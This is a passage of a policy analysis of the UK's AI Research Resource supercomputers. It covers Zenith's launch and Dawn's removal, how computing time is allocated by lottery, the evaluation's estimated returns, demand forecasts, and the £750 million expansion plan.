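UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* calls Zenith "the UK's largest AI-for-science platform", a phrase Cambridge also uses. The same page calls Isambard-AI the UK's most powerful public computing facility. Isambard-AI has over nine times as many chips as Zenith had in its Linpack test, and researchers also use it for science, so both claims can be true only if "AI-for-science" means a machine built to combine AI with simulation, as Cambridge says Zenith is.

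### When the new capacity arrived

The government promised the increase "by spring 2026" in one part of the January press release and "as early as Spring 2026" in another. The second phrase is looser because it gives the earliest date rather than a deadline.

In the University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, the university's computing team described the launch as the result of "18 months of intense work". That puts the start of work on the machine around the end of 2024, more than a year before the government announced the money.

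The data centre also needed more electricity and cooling. According to the University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption*, the university planned in March 2026 to raise the power limit of the main data hall from 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts in April, and to shut down most or all of Dawn for a few days during the work. In late April, Narayan gave Parliament the number of chips at each AIRR site, and Dawn was the only Cambridge machine listed.

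James Frith, a technology minister, and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, attended the official launch on 10 June, according to Munson (2026) in *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer*. That date was still in spring by the astronomical definition, which runs until the solstice in late June, but not by the Met Office's, which ends on 31 May.

When researchers could use the machine matters more. A few people had access around the time of the launch. The University of Cambridge reported that Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, told guests at the launch that a team was using Zenith to retrain IceNet, a model that forecasts Arctic sea ice. Early access for other users began in August. UKRI didn't add Zenith to its Gateway route, which is open to first-time users, until 15 October. Zenith was due to reach full production in the fourth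 quarter of 2026, and there is no sign of an announcement that it has.

The government can fairly say that it had a working machine to show by about the time it promised, but "by spring" applied to the hardware, not the service. Most researchers waited at least two months longer, and newcomers who applied through the Gateway route waited four. That isn't a bad delay for a new supercomputer, and it's much better than the energy project's record.

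There may be another interruption soon. In March the university provisionally scheduled the last stage of the power work for 8 to 15 December, with a full shutdown of up to eight days. It didn't list Zenith among the affected services, but it did list the storage system where it tells Zenith's users to keep their software and data. They could lose access to their files even if Zenith stays on.

### Whether Dawn has been retired

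Dawn is no longer part of the AIRR. UKRI removed it from the Gateway route on the same day it added Zenith, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. The change came some time after July, when the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* still described both Cambridge machines as part of the programme.

It is less clear whether Dawn is still running. The university's guide to Zenith still mentioned Dawn's login system in November. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that Dawn ranked 117th on that month's TOP500 list. The ranking is weak evidence that Dawn is still running, because a machine can stay on the list with an old score, and Dawn's score hasn't changed since 2023. Cambridge doesn't appear to have announced a closing date. It may be keeping Dawn for its own researchers or letting existing projects finish.

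Limited electricity would be a good reason to close Dawn. Sunrise needs 1.4 megawatts for its 672 GPUs and other equipment, so Zenith probably needs around 1.2 megawatts. If Zenith is in the same hall as Dawn, it would use about two thirds of the new 1.8-megawatt limit, and the hall also has to power the university's other research computers.

Either way, AIRR applicants can no longer use Dawn. Zenith provides 35 petaflop/s on the Linpack measure, so their net gain is the difference between the two machines, about 15 petaflop/s.

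## Who uses the public supercomputers and what the spending returns

A supercomputer can do far less work than its speed allows. Installed capacity is the time the machine could supply if it never stopped. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply 47.7 million GPU hours a year, and Zenith's 576 GPUs (if that number is right) about 5 million. Allocated capacity is the time managers have promised to projects, and used capacity is the time the projects' programs are running. A team allocated 10,000 hours might use only 2,000 because of software problems, and the rest is wasted unless another project can use it.

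The chip count Narayan gave Parliament in April measures installed capacity. The government doesn't appear to publish regular figures for the hours allocated or used, so outsiders can't easily tell how busy the machines are.

### How researchers and firms get time

The AIRR gives out computing time but no money. The table combines the June guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* with later details of two of the routes.

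| Route | Who it is for | GPU hours | Time to use them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, firms and other bodies, especially first-time users | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open in June, with no closing date |
| Innovator | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed in January 2026 |
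| AI open access call | Ambitious science projects, on Isambard-AI only | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |

*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* promised more ways for large projects to get access as the service grew. In July the government added a call for applications to use cloud computing. Small firms can also apply for computing time through Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund for AI start-ups.

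With 10,000 GPU hours, a team could run 64 GPUs for about six and a half days, or four to five GPUs continuously for three months. The Gateway limit is the same on both machines, but on paper each Zenith GPU does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an Isambard-AI chip. An applicant whose program runs well on AMD chips should therefore probably ask for Zenith.

#### The Gateway lottery

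One member of staff reads each Gateway application, according to UKRI. The reader checks what is new about the project's use of AI, what the project will produce and whether it supports government priorities. Staff then sort the applications into three tiers.

Time on the AIRR is allocated every fortnight, starting with the top tier of applications. If there isn't enough for everyone in that tier, selection is partly random, with priority for people who have never used the AIRR. Some applications in the middle tier may also get time, again partly at random, and the bottom tier gets none. Successful applicants should be able to start about a month after applying. A team that has used more than 90% of its time can ask once for another 50%.

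Choosing at random is reasonable because a single reader can't reliably tell the 20th best application from the 21st. A draw is also quicker than a second round of reviews, and it can't favour famous universities. The main drawback is that unlucky applicants have to apply again, because UKRI doesn't carry their applications over to the next round.

According to *AI open access call* (2026), applicants for the larger projects had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was automatically rejected. UKRI split the reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. The call offered up to 8 million GPU hours, enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. This was about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The government can also pause a project to make room for urgent national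 work.

#### What firms have to contribute

Free computing time is a subsidy, and UK subsidy rules limit how much of a firm's project it can cover, though universities are exempt. The firm has to pay for the rest, which can include software development and staff training.

Suppose a GPU hour is worth £2, which is an invented price. A Gateway award of 10,000 hours would then be worth £20,000, and a firm would have to spend at least this much of its own money on the project:

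| Size of firm | Feasibility study or industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | £8,600 (subsidy of up to 70%) | £24,400 (up to 45%) |
| Medium | £13,300 (up to 60%) | £37,100 (up to 35%) |
| Large | £20,000 (up to 50%) | £60,000 (up to 25%) |

Experimental development gets a smaller subsidy because it is closer to a product on sale, so public help is more likely to be unfair to competitors. A start-up that already employs programmers could easily meet these conditions, but a founder working alone without pay might struggle to show enough spending.

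### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026, BIST published an evaluation of the AIRR's first phase, written by the consultancy London Economics. According to the contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2025), the first phase was a £250 million project, and the evaluation would examine whether the AIRR had improved the public provision of computing and access to it.

According to Salmon, the consultants called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

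The number of projects is good evidence that researchers wanted the machines. The two-fifths figure is weaker evidence, because users decided for themselves what counted as an innovation. Users who got nothing from the AIRR may also have been less likely to reply, and those who wanted more free computing time had a reason to be positive. Some of the innovations might have happened anyway on a university's own computers or a commercial cloud service.

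BIST describes the study as a baseline evaluation, which records the starting position for later comparisons. The official *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments to plan these comparisons early. UKRI could use the Gateway lottery to do the next stage cheaply. Applicants in the same tier who win or lose by chance should be similar in other ways, so UKRI could ask both groups two years later what they had produced. It would have to compare first-time users only with other first-time users, and allow for losers who won computing time later. The result would still be much more convincing than a survey of winners' satisfaction.

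The consultants found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period they studied, but warned that demand was beginning to look "constrained by system capacity", particularly because Sovereign AI had started giving computing time to start-ups. This supports buying more machines, though the evaluation covered Dawn and Isambard-AI, so it can't show how useful Zenith is.

### The estimate of £6 for every £1

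BIST's companion report on the UK's wider spending on AI computing gives a central estimate of £6 returned to the economy for every £1 of public money. The report probably resulted from a £214,422.50 contract that DSIT gave London Economics in December 2025 to develop a way to measure these benefits (Contracts Finder, 2025).

Isambard-AI officially opened in July 2025, and a new drug or product can take a decade to reach customers, so most of the £6 must be a forecast. The same consultants, London Economics, had more history to work with in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026). They estimated a return of £8.30 per £1 for ARCHER2, an older machine in Edinburgh, with more than £4.2 billion of benefits over five years. The estimates may use different methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI machines are a worse investment.

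Any estimate of this kind depends heavily on what would have happened without the machine. Suppose £10 million of computing supports projects that produce £60 million of benefits, a return of £6 per £1. Three adjustments could reduce it:

- If a third of the benefits would have come anyway, because those teams would have paid for commercial computing, the return falls to £4.
- If half the credit for the rest belongs to the grants that paid the researchers, it falls to £2.
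- If the benefits arrive ten years after the spending, the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year reduces it to about £1.40.

The sizes of these adjustments are invented, and the £6 may already allow for some of them. But they show how reasonable choices can reduce an excellent estimated return to a modest one. A few big successes could also account for most of the benefits, in which case the average would not represent a typical project.

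The £6 is also an average across all the spending, so it would be a mistake to assume the next £1 billion will return £6 billion. If UKRI chooses well, the best projects get time first, and a machine 20 times the size would have to accept many weaker ones. But a larger machine may also allow some valuable projects that are impossible on today's machines.

### How much computing the UK will want

In another report for BIST, the consultancy Technopolis estimates current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard, and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon. Demand would have to roughly double every year to reach that level.

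Supplying 33 to 40 billion hours would take around 4 million H100s running continuously. The chips alone would need about 3 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant is designed to produce. The 2031 figure would need about 126 million H100s and 88 gigawatts, nearly twice Great Britain's peak demand on a winter evening. The UK could not meet demand on that scale from its own sites by 2031, but the forecast isn't impossible, because newer chips do much more work per watt and data centres abroad can serve British users.

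The report also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. The 15% figure probably reflects where the people surveyed said they did their computing. It can't be a share of those hours, because the two AIRR machines together supply less than 0.2% of them. Almost half of users relied on local or private clusters, industry made heavy use of commercial cloud services, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use.

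*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, by Technopolis and London Economics, acknowledges that its survey probably overrepresents people who already use national facilities, because of how it invited responses. That would make the national machines look more important than they are. The survey also asked about expected future use, and researchers who pay nothing for computing have little reason to give a low estimate.

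The report found that AI-related research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, rising by more than 200% in five years, and it concludes that demand will spread across many subjects. That is plausible, but a subject that starts with very little AI research can triple it and still need few GPUs, and a historian who mentions AI in a paper may not have used a supercomputer.

Even after its planned twentyfold expansion, the AIRR would supply less than 0.1% of the computing power the UK is forecast to need in 2031, so it matters a great deal which projects get to use it.

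### Whether more computing leads to better public services

The UK government included the Cambridge expansion among its plans "to put data to work to improve lives". More computing power will improve a public service only if researchers can use the machine, suitable projects get time on it, those projects produce working tools, and the service adopts them.

#### Can researchers use it?

The evaluation suggests that most users of the first two machines could. Zenith's AMD chips add a complication. Programs written entirely in PyTorch should mostly run unchanged, but many teams speed up their work with extra code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own chips. AMD's tools translate much of this code, but someone still has to check that the results are right and the program hasn't become slower. Teams that adapted their software to Dawn's Intel chips have to adapt it again.

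This matters most for small projects. A Gateway team that spends four weeks on conversion loses almost a third of its three months, and UKRI doesn't let teams defer the start after making the award. Isambard-AI has Nvidia chips, so teams could apply for time there instead. If too many do, Isambard-AI will have a queue while part of Zenith sits idle.

#### Do suitable projects get time?

The selection process favours research, which is the AIRR's purpose. The UK government argued in its compute roadmap for a more strategic approach focused on outcomes, and Gateway applicants have to explain how they support official priorities, including the NHS. But the open access call's priority subjects were fusion, materials, quantum technology, engineering biology, medical research and AI for scientific discovery, of which only medical research has an obvious link to a public service. A council with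 a good idea for social care could apply to Gateway, but it would need staff who can program a supercomputer.

#### Do the projects produce working tools?

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes one user, Astronomical AI, a small British firm developing tools to diagnose lung cancer and plan radiotherapy. The firm used Isambard-AI to train and test models on a large collection of CT scans. This is the kind of work the AIRR should support, but a model that does well on stored scans still needs regulatory approval and tests with patients before a hospital can rely on it.

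The government's *AI for Science Strategy* also cites RETFound, a model from Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London that detects eye disease and can also predict heart disease. Its developers published it in 2023, two years before Isambard-AI opened, which shows that useful medical AI doesn't always need a new national supercomputer.

#### Do services adopt them?

The argument has the least evidence here. If the survey's two-fifths figure held for all 414 university projects, about 166 would have led to something new. The government doesn't appear to have published how many of these are now used by a hospital, council or department.

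Adoption also depends on things a supercomputer can't provide. The IMF says the UK's gains from AI depend partly on skills, regulation and finance, as well as infrastructure. A hospital may need new computers, staff training and a budget for the licence before a lung cancer tool helps patients.

Many AI tools for public services don't need the AIRR. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, an assistant for civil servants that uses existing language models. DBT (2026) published the evaluation in September, 18 months after the trial ended, a delay that a faster supercomputer would not have shortened.

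The Cambridge expansion is therefore much easier to justify as science policy than as a way to improve public services. If ministers want both, they could reserve some AIRR time for projects where a hospital or council has already agreed to test the result.

### The plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold

Zenith is part of a plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 AI exaflops to 420. The roadmap pledged more than £1 billion for this. The biggest purchase so far is a £750 million machine that DSIT calls "heterogeneous", meaning it will combine several types of chip.

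The machine will be designed largely for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training a new one. Inference has become more important as researchers set AI agents to work on long tasks, because an agent may call on a model thousands of times. DSIT divided the budget into three parts:

- £150 million for new types of inference chip, through an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product before it is fully proven
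- £250 million for more specialised hardware later
- £350 million for chips from established manufacturers, the data centre and other infrastructure.

DSIT expected to award the first part in the summer of 2026. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported that the contracts would go to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Officials expect them to support more than 450 UK jobs. Buying from young firms could give the country a chip industry as well as a computer, but researchers would bear some of the risk, because new chips may arrive late or need software that doesn't exist yet. Adopting them could be much harder than the move to AMD.

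The first phase is due in early 2028 and needs up to 10 megawatts of power. The full system is due in the financial year 2029/30 and needs 20 to 30. The hall in Cambridge that the university upgraded this year has a limit of 1.8 megawatts, so it couldn't house even the first phase. DSIT asked possible hosts to come forward by 10 August, and there is no sign that the government has chosen one. The team behind Isambard-AI wants to build a bigger machine in the field opposite, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

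The £750 million may not be enough to reach the target of 420 AI exaflops. Zenith cost £36 million and supplies about 5.8. At that price, £750 million would buy about 120, which would bring the AIRR to around 150, or seven times its 2025 size. To reach 420 with the £750 million machine alone, the government would need it to provide more than three times as much computing per pound as Zenith did. Chips improve quickly, so this is possible by 2030, and the rest of the £1 billion would help. The government could also report a figure closer to the target by counting 4-bit calculations instead of 8-bit ones, but this would make the twentyfold target as hard to check as the sixfold one.

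The next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is separate from the AIRR and doesn't count towards its target. The government set aside £750 million for it, though according to Salmon, Labour and the previous Conservative government have long disagreed about whether the money was ever available. The machine will serve researchers in many fields, including those who run high-precision simulations. It will probably be more useful than the AIRR to a climate scientist whose model needs 64-bit numbers.
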